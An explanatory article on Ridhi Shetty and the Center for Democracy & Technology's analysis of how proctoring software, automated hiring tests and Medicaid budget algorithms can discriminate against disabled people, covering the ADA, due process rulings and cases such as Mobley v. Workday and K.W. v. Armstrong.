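# Ridhi Shetty and the Center for Democracy & Technology on algorithmic discrimination and civil rights

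## Who is Ridhi Shetty, and how does she say data leads to discrimination?

Ridhi Shetty is a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a US nonprofit that works on technology policy and civil liberties. She writes about algorithmic discrimination, which occurs when an automated system wholly or partly causes unjustified worse treatment or outcomes for a legally protected group. She focuses on systems that employers, schools, landlords and police forces already use to make or strongly shape decisions about people. Some of these systems use a fixed formula, and others use a trained model. Her work on them does not imply a position on other risks from AI.

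Shetty briefed National Press Foundation fellows on data and discrimination in November 2022. According to the foundation, she holds a bachelor's degree from Rutgers University-Newark and a law degree from American University in Washington, D.C. Before law school she worked at Aljira, a Newark nonprofit that used art to foster community. She was later a student attorney in American University's Women and the Law Clinic, and she interned at the District of Columbia Office of Human Rights. By July 2020 she was writing for CDT, and the foundation lists her title there as policy counsel in the Privacy & Data Project.

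CDT is nonpartisan, with headquarters in Washington and a second office in Brussels. Nearly all of Shetty's work for it is joint or was published under CDT's name alone, so it is hard to tell which views are hers personally. *Ableism And Disability Discrimination in New Surveillance Technologies*, a four-author report by Brown, Shetty and colleagues (2022), is the fullest statement of the argument about data and disability, and covers schools, policing, health care and the workplace. Lydia X. Z. Brown specialized in disability rights, Matthew Scherer in workers' rights and Andrew Crawford in health data, but the report has no note of who wrote which chapter. CDT also treats such reports as its own evidence, and cited this one in comments to a federal agency (CDT, 2023). The best source for Shetty's own words is *Disability Discrimination and Automated Surveillance Technologies*, a podcast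 interview with her and Brown by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank.

### The legal terms

In US discrimination law, disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, usually on purpose. Disparate impact means that a rule that looks neutral harms a protected group without sufficient justification, whatever the intent.

Suppose a landlord's screening software rejects every applicant with an arrest record. Disabled people are almost 44 percent more likely to be arrested than nondisabled people, according to research that Brown and colleagues cite, so the rule turns away a larger share of them even though it doesn't mention disability. Many of those arrests never led to a conviction, and the Department of Housing and Urban Development has advised landlords against using such records. The arrest record is a proxy, a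 piece of data that stands in for a protected trait. In the CSIS interview, Shetty lists many possible proxies for disability, including online activity, location, purchases and payments, and education and employment history.

The main US law against disability discrimination is the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 (ADA). It binds employers, state and local governments, and businesses open to the public. The older Rehabilitation Act covers programs that receive federal money. The ADA also requires reasonable accommodation, meaning a change to a test, job or service that lets a disabled person take part on equal terms, unless the change would impose an undue hardship. Refusing an accommodation can break the law even without proof that a rule harms disabled people as a group. This matters for several of the cases below, which are about accommodation.

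Shetty told CSIS that data-driven systems have become "an instrumentality for discrimination", because public and private bodies can "disguise their discriminatory behavior with these seemingly neutral systems". The word "disguise" suggests intentional discrimination, or disparate treatment, but most of the examples she and her co-authors give don't require intent.

### From data to penalty

The causal account in the 2022 report has four steps. An institution collects data on how people behave. The institution or its software vendor then defines usual behavior, by writing rules or by training a model on past records. The software flags people who depart from that definition, and somebody acts on the flag. Describing the second step, Brown told CSIS that many of these technologies presume "a correct or normal way for a person to function". Shetty focuses on design. People often tell her that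 AI will be less biased than humans, and she answers that a system applies, at scale, whatever standards its designers gave it, so the source of those standards needs examining.

Exam proctoring is a good example of these steps. Schools, universities and bar examiners widely adopted remote proctoring during the COVID-19 pandemic. The software may record test-takers through the webcam and microphone and log their keystrokes, mouse movements and screen contents. It often also matches their faces to photos. The norm consists largely of exam rules that require test-takers to stay in view of the camera, keep silent, be alone and open no other program. Departures count as possible cheating. A student with a bowel condition who needs a long bathroom break departs from the norm, and so does a blind student whose screen reader is a second program. The penalty can be an investigation or discipline.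 Even without a penalty, Brown pointed out, students have to either disclose a disability beforehand and hope for an accommodation or prove afterwards that they did not cheat.

Brown and colleagues print the account of Courtney Bergan, who has low vision and post-traumatic stress disorder and took the law school admission test under remote proctoring. Bergan had approved breaks for food, medication and the restroom, but the remote proctor refused them, and by the last section Bergan was clicking through answers just to finish. This harm is documented, though a human proctor refused the breaks and no algorithm raised a flag. Bergan also has an eye condition that causes uncontrolled eye movement, and expects it to trigger a flag in some future exam.

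The lawsuit *Gordon v. State Bar of California* was also about a refusal to make exceptions to rules. Three disabled law graduates asked the state bar to adapt its remote exam, for instance by allowing scratch paper, a paper copy or unscheduled bathroom breaks. They offered to film their workspace with a second device and to scan the bathroom by webcam before using it, but the bar insisted that they take the exam in person during the pandemic.

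Proctoring software itself fails at face matching, and the best evidence of this concerns race. Kiana Caton, a Black law graduate, planned to keep a light on her face throughout a two-day bar exam so that the software would detect her, though the light sometimes gave her headaches. An Arab American examinee tried at least 75 times to verify his identity. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study of three commercial programs that classify faces by gender, found error rates up to 34 percentage points higher for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men. By 2022 the National Institute of Standards and Technology was reporting large improvements for women of color, but its tests do not cover disability. Brown and colleagues conclude that errors on disabled people's faces "likely" remain, and they expect problems for groups including people with craniofacial conditions or albinism. They cite one study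 in which blind and low-vision people struggled to take usable selfies, but Brown conceded to CSIS that the data on disability are "rather limited".

The proctoring chapter has strong evidence of refused accommodations and of software misreading faces. Its evidence is weaker for the theory's central case, in which software flags a disabled student for a disability-related behavior and the student is then penalized. In a survey by the National Disabled Law Students Association, many students said they feared this. The chapter doesn't compare flag rates for disabled and nondisabled examinees, which would be the most useful evidence.

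More accurate software would help with misread faces, but it would not help the student who needs the bathroom, because the software correctly detects the absence and the rule causes the harm. So Shetty does not think a human check at the end is enough. She told CSIS that "we don't only mean a human is signing off on the ultimate decision" when talking about human oversight. She also wants people to examine a tool before an institution buys it, keep reviewing it in use, and refuse tools with a record of harm. She added that CDT supports a ban on automated proctoring. The 2022 report's recommendations to schools are milder, and include outside audits, easier accommodations and a right to opt out of invasive systems.

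### Policing, health care and work

The clearest numbers on disability come from school threat assessment, where a team, sometimes using software, judges whether a student is dangerous. In one New Mexico district, disabled students were 18 percent of enrollment but the subjects of 56 percent of threat assessments. In a federally funded study, students in special education were 3.9 times as likely as others to be referred. Vendors now sell tools to automate this process, but these figures do not show that the tools made the disparity worse.

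In Florida, the Pasco County Sheriff's Office kept secret lists of students it considered at risk of future crime. Students could be listed for D grades, three or four absences in a quarter, or being a victim of domestic violence. The lists and criteria are documented. Brown and colleagues add that disabled students without proper support are more likely to get Ds and miss school, which seems right, but they do not say how many of the listed students were disabled. They also argue that predictive policing software will send more officers to neighborhoods where more disabled people live, because disability is more common among poor people and in communities of color, police already concentrate where those people live, and the software learns from police records. Each premise has a source, and the conclusion is a reasonable inference from them.

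In health care, some people must accept monitoring to get help. Federal law requires states to use electronic visit verification, which logs when and where a home-care worker helps a disabled person on Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes. Wiley Reading, a personal care attendant, told the authors that the system cannot record two carers working at once, as when one trains another, and that its timesheet errors cost him wages. Reporters at ProPublica found an insurer using data from patients' sleep apnea machines to decide whether to pay for the machines. The authors also warn of a possible future harm. Researchers have built models that predict mental illness from social media posts, and employers and landlords could adopt them.

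The report's first-person example from the workplace is an academic adviser, given the pseudonym Alma, whose supervisor used administrator access to watch Alma's calendar. When the supervisor saw that Alma took breaks between meetings, which Alma needed because of disability, the supervisor began to micromanage Alma's schedule. The advising software counted meetings with students, and that count became the measure of success. Here a manager enforced a standard that came from software, which is probably more common than dismissal by algorithm, though the report cites press coverage of such dismissals at Amazon warehouses. The report argues that employers violate the ADA if they use monitoring software to disadvantage disabled workers, or if they give those workers no chance to ask for an accommodation. It also notes that the federal institute for research on workplace safety had published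 no study of such software.

### Biometrics

Four months before the surveillance report, CDT made a related argument to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which had asked for comments on biometric technologies, which identify people or infer their state of mind from faces, voices or movements. CDT alone signed its *RFI Response* (2022), so the views in it are CDT's and not Shetty's personally. The response lists three sources of bias. Training data may leave out or misrepresent disabled people, a tool's purpose or design may rest on a judgment about their worth, or its makers may never have considered disability.

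Some benefits agencies verify applicants by facial recognition with a "liveness test" in which the person must nod at the camera or look into it, and a blind applicant may be unable to pass without help. Developers of image-based diagnostic tools drew disproportionately on patients from California, New York and Massachusetts, which all have disability rates below the national average. Tools that look for autism in facial expressions tend to use white, masculine patients as the standard, so CDT expects them to miss autism in women and people of color, as human diagnosis already does. Shops have tried software that treats an unusual gait as a sign of shoplifting. CDT predicts that this software will flag disabled shoppers but cites no case in which it did.

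The comments also recognize the benefits of biometrics. Voice control lets people run their homes without an assistant, and automatic captions depend on voice data. CDT argued that disabled people therefore often cannot put privacy first, and that policy should reduce the risk without taking away the tool. Shetty made a similar point when a CSIS interviewer asked her about privacy law. She said that if the law limited what companies collect, store and share, people would not have to choose between protecting their data and getting support. Such limits apply at the first of the four steps, before there is a norm that anyone can depart from.

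### Why disability claims are rare

Shetty told CSIS that she did not think anyone had yet brought a legal claim against these technologies on the basis of disability. Her explanation is mostly that people lack information. For example, an employer may use software to score the tone of a call-center worker's customer calls. A flat or halting voice may result from a disability, but the worker sees only a low score and may not know that the software rated tone. Some people do not know that they have a disability, and others are afraid to disclose one.

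*Gordon*, which her report describes, seems to conflict with that statement. The two are consistent if she meant claims that a system's scoring or flagging was itself discriminatory. The California graduates knew which rule shut them out because the bar had refused their requests, but someone rejected by a hidden score has no such refusal to point to.

Shetty observed that data on disability are hard to get because of stigma, because many people lack a diagnosis, and because the same disability differs from person to person. Without such data, it is hard for auditors to show that a tool is free of disability bias, and also for critics like Shetty to measure that bias.

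## How can an automated hiring test break disability law?

Two years before the surveillance report, CDT published *Algorithm-driven Hiring Tools* (2020), a shorter report about job applications. A later CDT study, *Screened Out* (Luria, Scherer and colleagues, 2024), credits it to Lydia X. Z. Brown, Ridhi Shetty and M. Richardson. The three researched hiring-test vendors and compared the vendors' products with what the ADA requires. They did not try the products on applicants, so the report is a legal argument about what such tests are likely to do. They conclude that many of the tests fall far short of the law and that some may be impossible to fix.

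In 2023, the chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law against private employers, suggested that about 83 percent of employers used some form of automated hiring tool.

### How a vendor builds a test

A vendor typically starts by testing employees whom the employer already considers successful and gathering data on their job performance, such as whether they hit their sales quotas. Software then looks for correlations between test results and performance. If the best salespeople tend to come out as "optimistic", the tool gives applicants credit for optimism. An applicant's score in effect measures how closely they resemble the employees who did well before.

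Brown, Shetty and Richardson sort the products into four types. Resume screeners look for particular terms or patterns. Face and voice tools analyze facial movements, word choice and voice in video interviews. Games record applicants' right and wrong answers and their reaction times. Trait tests are online questionnaires that grade personality or cognitive ability.

An automated hiring test can disadvantage disabled applicants by comparing them with a company's star performers, who may include few disabled people or none. The authors cite figures showing that about 37 percent of disabled people had jobs, compared with 79 percent of other people. A resume screener that learned from past hires may look for activities or jobs that an applicant's disability ruled out, and miss the same skills learned another way. It may also reject people for a gap in employment, even one spent in cancer treatment.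 A correlation between a trait and good performance also does not show that the job requires the trait. A pessimist may sell just as much as an optimist, so the authors would rather have employers assess how an applicant approaches sales than how hopeful the applicant feels about them.

### What the ADA forbids

The ADA's employment rules cover employers and employment agencies, but not private employers with fewer than 15 employees. A test can satisfy one of these rules and still break another.

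Some tests come in a format that an applicant cannot use. One vendor showed applicants pictures and had them click "Me" or "Not Me". Another had them click when a red dot appeared but not when a green one did. Someone who cannot move a mouse can do neither, and a color-blind person may fail the second. A person who does not speak cannot complete a spoken video interview. The employer must offer a reasonable accommodation, such as a live interview, written answers or an interpreter, unless it can prove undue hardship. It must also treat applicants who use the alternative the same as other applicants.

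Applicants can ask for an accommodation only if they know they need one. A color-blind person will notice that a test depends on color, but an autistic person recording a video interview may not know that software is scoring eye contact with the camera. Brown, Shetty and Richardson therefore want employers to explain in detail how a test works before anyone takes it. They looked at vendors' websites and found that most did not mention the duty to accommodate.

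A test that everyone can use may still break the rule against criteria that "screen out" disabled people. The employer has a defense if the criterion is job-related and consistent with business necessity, but saving time and money is not enough. The authors' clearest example is a test in which applicants match pictures of faces to emotions. Autistic people generally do worse on it. If the job does not require identifying emotions, the authors consider the test illegal. If the job does require it, as customer service might, the test may still be a poor measure, because an autistic employee may have other ways of working out how a customer feels. The rule protects individuals as well as groups, so a rejected applicant does not always need statistics about other people to show that a test violated it.

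Even a job-related test may be unlawful if it rejects someone who could do the job with an accommodation. Suppose a game accurately measures a mental skill that the job calls for. An applicant who lacks that skill may still be able to do the job with a calculator or an assistive device, and the ADA requires the employer to judge the applicant with that help included. The game's score doesn't account for that help. The Center for Democracy & Technology thinks better engineering may not remove this conflict, since the law requires an individual assessment and employers buy these tests to process applicants in bulk.

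The ADA also bans medical exams before a job offer. A hiring test may count as one if it uses the methods of clinical diagnosis or if medical professionals conduct it. The paper covers this ban in only one sentence, with a note citing a 2005 appeals court case against Rent-A-Center and Target's agreement to pay $2.8 million over an EEOC discrimination finding.

### The four-fifths rule

Vendors often respond to worries about bias by auditing their tests, commonly using the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, if a protected group passes at less than 80 percent of the majority group's rate, the gap is too large, and the vendor adjusts the tool. Brown, Shetty and Richardson think this works badly for disability, because disabled people vary so much and because of the shortage of data that Shetty has described. A test may hurt some disabled applicants and not affect others, and the same person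 may perform differently from one day to the next.

A hiring test can satisfy the four-fifths rule and still reject every applicant with a particular disability. Suppose 100 nondisabled and 100 disabled applicants take a test, and 50 nondisabled and 42 disabled applicants pass it. The ratio of the pass rates is 0.42 / 0.50 = 0.84, so the test satisfies the rule. But 10 of the disabled applicants are autistic, and the test rejects all 10. The other 90 pass at a rate of almost 47 percent, close to the nondisabled rate, so the combined rate hides the result for the autistic applicants.

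An auditor who knew which applicants were autistic would notice at once that all 10 had failed. If each had an even chance of passing, that would happen only about once in a thousand times. If only two had disclosed their autism, the auditor would see just two rejections, which would happen by chance one time in four. The missing data is therefore a bigger problem than the rule's arithmetic. The audit also wouldn't settle the legal question, because any of the 10 could still argue that the test screened them out for a reason unrelated to the job.

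### Are algorithms easier to check than people?

Kim and Eisler, in *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, a 2026 essay in the *Stanford Law Review*, argue that discrimination is easier to detect in an algorithm than in a manager's decisions, the opposite of what civil rights advocates believe. A manager may judge two identical resumes differently depending on mood or the time of day. An algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, so an investigator can run it on a large set of applicants, split the results by race and measure the gap. This requires only the inputs and outputs, so it works even if nobody understands how the model reaches its results.

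They also see an advantage in court. A plaintiff in a disparate impact case has to identify the specific practice that causes the harm. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the plaintiffs could not sue as one class over decisions that Wal-Mart had left to thousands of individual managers. An algorithm, by contrast, is a single practice. The employer has to justify the specific features the model uses, and the plaintiff can propose removing one and measure what changes.

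Kim and Eisler admit that this advantage has not yet led to many successful lawsuits. Applicants often do not know that an algorithm assessed them, and they see only their own result. Kim and Eisler propose testing the software with fictitious applicants, requiring reports of outcomes by protected group, and giving regulators the right to see those totals.

This is persuasive for race and sex, but it answers less than half of the problem for disability. Outcome reports need to record who is disabled and in what way, and asking applicants for this raises privacy problems. The federal form that Kim and Eisler take as their model covers race, ethnicity and sex, but not disability. Fictitious applicants can work for testing how resumes are sorted. In one 2024 study that Luria and colleagues cite, rankings by resume sorters built on OpenAI's GPT-4 were biased when a resume listed awards or activities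 that suggested a disability. It is much harder to invent an autistic person's reaction times in a game or facial expressions in an interview, so an investigator would have to recruit many real people with each disability.

Kim and Eisler's argument does help a disabled applicant who has shown that a test screened them out. The ADA then also requires the employer to prove that the test is job-related and necessary, and an employer that cannot explain its own software will find this difficult. But Kim and Eisler count consistency as a strength, and it is one of CDT's objections, because a test that treats everyone identically makes no allowance for accommodation.

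### CDT's requests and the federal guidance

The 2020 report recommends that employers and vendors first analyze how a test can discriminate and how to prevent that, and ideally ask whether the test is appropriate at all. Those that go ahead should include disabled people in the design team, test only skills that the job requires, and tell applicants how the tool may interpret traits related to disability. They should keep the data that an audit needs, hire independent auditors, and examine how the tool affects people with different disabilities, case by case as well as statistically. The report also suggests that employers send a share of all applicants through a process without the algorithm, so that using the alternative would not identify anyone as disabled.

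The authors wanted the EEOC to open investigations on its own initiative, reach out to employers, and issue new guidance on hiring tests that expressly covered disability. The agency would then not have to wait for a complaint from an applicant who may never learn why the software rejected them.

The agency issued its guidance, *The ADA and AI*, in May 2022. The Department of Justice, which enforces the ADA against state and local government employers, published its own document that year, *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring*. The department's document closely resembles CDT's argument, though this doesn't prove that CDT influenced it. The department warned that comparing applicants with successful current employees may discriminate, because employers have historically shut disabled people out of many jobs. It also told employers that avoiding discrimination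 against blind applicants is not enough if a tool discriminates against applicants with autism or epilepsy. An employer can break the law by using another company's discriminatory software, even without meaning to discriminate.

The EEOC removed several AI documents from its website on January 27, 2025, after President Trump ordered a review of the previous administration's AI policies, according to Cullen's *AI Guidance About-Face Shouldn't Alter Employers' Approach* (2025). The law firm Seyfarth lists the ADA document among them in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). One EEOC page on AI and the ADA remains, but the *National Law Review* found that its link to the detailed guidance no longer worked. The Justice Department's document was still online in July 2026. Neither document was binding, and the ADA has not changed, so employers have the same duties but less official help in understanding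 them.

Federal enforcement has also weakened. In June 2026 the Justice Department issued a legal opinion on disparate impact under Title VII, the main law on race and sex discrimination at work. According to Kim and Eisler, the administration indicated that it would stop pursuing disparate-impact claims under that law. The EEOC also plans to rescind the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which contain the four-fifths rule. The *National Law Review* reported that the agency's agenda projected final action in November 2026, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review. Losing the rule would have little direct effect on disabled applicants because it does so little to protect them.

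### What happened when disabled people took the tests

*Screened Out* supplies some of the evidence that the 2020 report lacked. CDT produced it with the American Association of People with Disabilities and Coworker.org, a workers' group. Its six authors list Shetty as a contributor. Seventeen disabled people took part, including 11 in or seeking hourly work and six lawyers or law students. Between November 2023 and May 2024, they attempted up to eight simulated hiring tests on commercial test preparation sites, in two sessions of up to two hours, and then gave an hour-long interview.

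Nine of the 17 people could not complete at least one test because of their disability, and seven more scored below the fifth percentile on at least one. The worst results came from an arithmetic game in which players pop bubbles containing the right sums before they vanish. Seven people could not finish it, nine scored below the fifth percentile, and only one did better. A lawyer with a brain injury who argues motions in court scored in the fourth percentile on one of the games.

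The study also included a test of faces and emotions much like the 2020 report's example. Two people could not complete it, and the other 15 averaged 31.2 out of 100 for accuracy. In the video interview, software labeled the facial expressions of 14 participants in each of nine answers. It labeled only one person "happy", in two answers, and labeled that person's other seven "disgust". One participant, whose face a shotgun blast had severely disfigured, pointed out that they could not really smile or frown.

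The study had no nondisabled comparison group, and the researchers acknowledge that they do not know how nondisabled people's faces would have scored. The percentiles do compare participants with other users of test preparation sites, but those users may be unusually well practiced. The researchers could not confirm that employers use identical versions of the tests, and they do not claim that their 17 participants represent disabled workers in general. However, the figures may understate the problem, because some people found the tests so difficult that they dropped out.

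The scores also support CDT's point about averages. On a test of workplace judgment, five of the seven participants with cognitive disabilities either could not finish or scored in the bottom quarter, while the other two reached the 67th and 72nd percentiles. Some participants liked doing part of an application at home in their own time. Some thought that better design would help, but most did not believe it could remove the bias. They broadly agreed that employers should not use the scores to screen people out.

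### *Mobley v. Workday*

The leading lawsuit over hiring algorithms includes a disability claim. Derek Mobley sued the software company Workday in 2023, alleging that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled, according to WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026). Mobley had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and was rejected every time, once in less than an hour.

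Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs, but in July 2024 a federal court in California let the disparate impact claims go ahead on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. In May 2025 the court let applicants over 40 join a collective age claim for the time being, and described Workday's recommendation system as a "unified policy". Kim and Eisler cite this as proof that an algorithm is the kind of single practice that the *Wal-Mart* plaintiffs could not find. A June 2026 ruling requires Workday to face claims under California law, as Claims Journal reported in *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

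The plaintiffs now want to represent nationwide classes of applicants who allege race, sex, age and disability discrimination. On November 10, 2026, Workday opposed this and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. In the two filings, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no single policy, because two different companies built the three disputed features and each customer decides whether and how to use them. It also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the 15,000. Workday says applicants were rejected or heard nothing from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature, and that the same happened with nearly 500 that had not. Most job applications end in rejection or silence anyway, so this would be a serious problem for the plaintiffs only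 if the rejection rates also matched.

Workday adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age because the data the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages. The information problem that Kim and Eisler describe has therefore persisted after three years of litigation, and disability is harder to record than age. Members of a disability class also need a common question for the court to decide, and Workday could point to the same variety among disabled people that CDT cites when it criticizes audits. The court has not decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. Judge Rita Lin will hear both of Workday's challenges on March 9, 2027.

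## When is an algorithm that cuts disability benefits unlawful?

A government that cuts someone's benefits has to give reasons, whereas private employers rarely have to tell rejected applicants how a hiring test scored them. The US Constitution requires due process, meaning notice, reasons and a fair hearing before the government takes away something a person is entitled to. Disabled people have won several cases over benefits algorithms.

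Brown, Richardson and colleagues, including Shetty and Andrew Crawford, reviewed about ten years of these lawsuits for CDT in *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations* (October 2020). They interviewed plaintiffs and the lawyers who brought the cases, and some of those lawyers commented on the draft. The report therefore gives mostly the plaintiffs' side, though many of its facts come from judges' rulings.

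It focuses on Medicaid home- and community-based services, which pay for help with everyday tasks such as eating and dressing so disabled people can live at home instead of in an institution. States must measure how much help each person needs, but the federal government does not tell them which tool to use. A nurse or social worker may decide, sometimes with wide discretion. Many states instead put the answers from an assessment into a formula that sets a person's hours or budget.

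### How Idaho set a care budget

Idaho adopted its system in 2011. An assessor filled in a copyrighted form that scored how much help a person needed with tasks such as feeding, toileting and dressing. The assessor then copied data by hand from about 17 pages into worksheets and a digital budget tool. The tool's formula, an Excel spreadsheet, estimated the cost of care for someone with those scores and set the person's budget at that amount. Program managers could raise the budget only if the person needed more for "health and safety", a term the state had not defined.

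Larkin Seiler has cerebral palsy and works for an engineering firm. His annual budget fell from $52,000 in 2007 to $28,000 by 2012. The 2007 figure predates the formula, so the formula may not explain the whole drop. Seiler became one of more than 4,000 people in the class action *K.W. v. Armstrong*, which began in 2012.

The lawsuit showed that Idaho had built the formula from only 733 of its 3,512 records, the ones it considered complete and reliable. If people with complicated needs were more likely to have incomplete records, the formula would have had little information about them. The judge found the sample small and unrepresentative, and saw a "high likelihood of human error" in the copying by hand. The state knew it should recalibrate the tool every year to reflect current costs, but did not. It also had no process for checking whether the budgets met people's needs, and it withheld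 parts of the assessment form and its results from the people it had assessed.

### Due process

The main precedent is *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). The Supreme Court held that before the government ends benefits that people rely on for food, housing or medical care, it must explain why and offer a hearing where they can present evidence and confront witnesses. Lower courts apply the same rule to reductions in benefits.

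Brown and colleagues describe four ways an algorithm can violate due process. The notice may not explain the cut, the tool may be so unreliable that its results are arbitrary, or the hearing may be unfair. The state may also fail to provide "ascertainable standards", which are written criteria detailed enough for people to judge whether a decision was fair.

In March 2016 the federal court ruled that Idaho's tool was unreliable and arbitrary and that the state's notices were inadequate. It also found that people with developmental disabilities could not appeal effectively without an explanation, written standards or help. The state had to find each person a suitable representative before confirming a cut.

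West Virginia kept secret which factors its home-care formula used and how it weighted them. In *Michael T. v. Bowling* (2016), a federal court held that people needed enough information to evaluate how the state set their budgets, but it did not rule that the budgets themselves were unlawful. In 2018 it approved a new notice that briefly explained the budget, along with a way to report errors before appealing. The Idaho court went further and found that state's formula itself too poor to use.

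Courts disagree about how much a notice must disclose. In Idaho, the notice had to give the reasons for a cut and the assessor's scores and observations, but it did not have to mention the budget tool. West Virginia's notice did not have to mention its tool either. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, a federal court in Arkansas required the notice to refer to the algorithm and the specific assessment answers behind the cut, but the notice did not have to explain in general how the algorithm worked.

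This matters because the error can be in the assessor's scores or in the formula applied to them. Someone who sees the scores can object that the assessor underestimated how much help they need with dressing. But they can't tell from the scores that the formula gives too little weight to dressing, or that the state built it from a fifth of its records. Idaho's plaintiffs learned about those faults only by suing. Brown and colleagues doubt that even the Arkansas notice is enough, since a person may need to know how other answers would have changed the result.

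None of these due process arguments requires proof of discrimination. A formula that is equally arbitrary for everyone still violates due process, so plaintiffs don't need the comparison data that is hard to get in hiring cases. But winning does not establish that a tool was biased against people with a particular disability.

### Changing the rules without asking the public

Under the federal Administrative Procedure Act and similar state laws, an agency usually has to publish a proposed rule and take comments before adopting it. Brown and colleagues argue that an agency also makes a new rule when it writes software that changes how it awards benefits, and so must consult the public.

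This argument succeeded in *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*. Bradley Ledgerwood has cerebral palsy, and Medicaid paid for 56 hours a week of care from his parents, based on a nurse's assessment. The state then switched to an algorithm that cut his care to 32 hours, although his condition had not changed, and his family began to consider a nursing facility. The average cut in the program was 43 percent. Some participants reported going without food or staying in soiled clothes.

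Arkansas had published a proposed rule, but the rule did not mention that an algorithm would replace the nurses' judgment. The state supreme court upheld a temporary order against the tool in 2017, and the plaintiffs later won a permanent injunction. Four days later, the state issued an emergency rule to keep using the algorithm. The trial court blocked this rule too and punished the state for contempt. About five months later, the state completed the normal process for an amended tool, and the court lifted the injunction.

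A win on this ground can be temporary because the agency can consult the public and then adopt much the same tool. The delay still helped in Arkansas, where thousands of people kept their benefits in the meantime and public comments led the state to overhaul the algorithm and describe it more clearly. Under continued public pressure, the legislature then made the agency abandon the algorithm. The replacement relies less on algorithms, though Brown and colleagues still consider it problematic.

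### The right to live in the community

The ADA requires states to serve disabled people in the most integrated setting appropriate to their needs. In *Olmstead v. L.C.* (1999), Georgia had kept two women with intellectual disabilities in locked psychiatric wards although they wanted to leave and their doctors agreed that they could live in the community. The Supreme Court held that such unjustified isolation is disability discrimination. Later courts extended the rule to people at risk of entering an institution, so someone who loses home care may not have to move into a nursing home before suing.

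This argument is the most directly about discrimination of the four in the 2020 report, but it had the weakest results. In *Brandy C. v. Palmer* (2018), Florida residents argued that a new budget algorithm would probably cut their care enough to put them at risk of institutionalization. The court ruled against them because nobody had yet lost benefits or was likely to, and it considered the risk too speculative.

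Plaintiffs in Idaho also raised an *Olmstead* claim, as did plaintiffs in Oregon, where an algorithm had cut service hours by 30 percent across the board. Both claims were on hold in 2020 while the states worked on new tools. The argument is probably strongest when a state has announced specific cuts and a person can show which hours of care keep them out of an institution. Even then, the state has some defense based on cost, because *Olmstead* allowed states to consider their resources and the needs of other disabled people.

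### Trade secrets

States often buy assessment tools from private vendors, who may refuse to disclose how the tools work. Idaho called its reasons for cutting benefits "trade secrets", according to *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a case page by the ACLU of Idaho, which represents the plaintiffs. The state later offered to show the budget information to the 12 residents who had sued if they promised to keep it secret, but they refused, the Associated Press (2016) reported. An early injunction stopped the cuts and required the state to publish its formulas. A federal appeals court upheld the injunction in 2015. It restored about $30 million a year in assistance, according to the National Law Review's *Settlement Expands Developmental Disabilities Benefits in Idaho*.

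Idaho also argued that the owner of the assessment form would lose money if people could copy it, and that people might learn to adjust their answers. The second concern is reasonable for any test that decides who gets money. The court let people see the parts they needed to challenge a cut, under an order protecting the material from wider release.

Brown and colleagues think secrecy is especially hard to defend here, because taxpayers fund the tools and recipients have a constitutional right to an explanation. They also see a problem with protective orders, which help only people already in court. They advise states, before signing a contract, to secure the right to disclose how a tool works. Advocates can also use public records laws, some of which cover software.

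Idaho's next attempt shows why the contract matters. The state settled the class action in 2016 and agreed to replace its budget tool. It chose the Supports Intensity Scale, an assessment that 20 states and the District of Columbia were using by 2023, according to the ACLU of Idaho. The publisher would not let Medicaid recipients see the user's manual. In August 2023 a magistrate judge ruled that withholding it unconditionally "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process", but did not order its full publication. The Idaho Business Review's *Federal judge makes ruling on Idaho Medicaid lawsuit* (2023) reported that the parties could agree on disclosure when a budget cut raised concerns about an assessment, or on other safeguards, such as independent assessors with access to the manual. The publisher then stopped working with Idaho.

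The state is not entirely to blame for this. Before choosing the scale, it consulted a working group that included the plaintiffs' own lawyers, and apparently nobody foresaw a dispute over the manual. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) found that the state had chosen the scale reasonably, but held it in contempt for missing a June 2022 deadline after deciding on its own to delay the new system. The judge ordered the state to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers for a year of monitoring but refused to impose new budget rules, remarking that federal courts "aren't at their best" when supervising settlements like this one.

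In January 2026 Idaho was "back to square one" and still looking for a new model, according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026). The original cuts have not returned, because until a new system is ready, each person's budget stays at the highest level they have received since July 2011 (Idaho Department of Health and Welfare, *About the KW Lawsuit*).

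But a protected budget doesn't guarantee care, because the due process ruling doesn't prevent lawmakers from cutting payments to the companies that provide it. In 2026 Idaho lawmakers cut $21.8 million from payments to companies that help disabled people live independently, for the year starting in July. Some justified this by pointing out that they had approved part of the money in 2022 for new services and a budget tool that never arrived, according to the Idaho Capital Sun's *Idaho lawmakers dodged Medicaid expansion repeal* (2026). Together with an earlier cut, this lowers the companies' rates by 10 percent, though the bill's supporters say rates are still 33 percent higher than four years earlier. The owner of one company said the 2022 money had let her raise staff pay from $12 to $18 an hour, and that any further cuts would probably force her to close.

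### The case for using algorithms

CDT later published *Rethinking the Loop* with the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, a project that supports advocates fighting benefit cuts. The report (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) lists states' reasons for using algorithms, including saving staff time, distributing scarce money, preventing fraud, and making decisions faster and more consistent. De Liban worked for Legal Aid of Arkansas during the fight over that state's algorithm, so he is not a neutral judge of these reasons.

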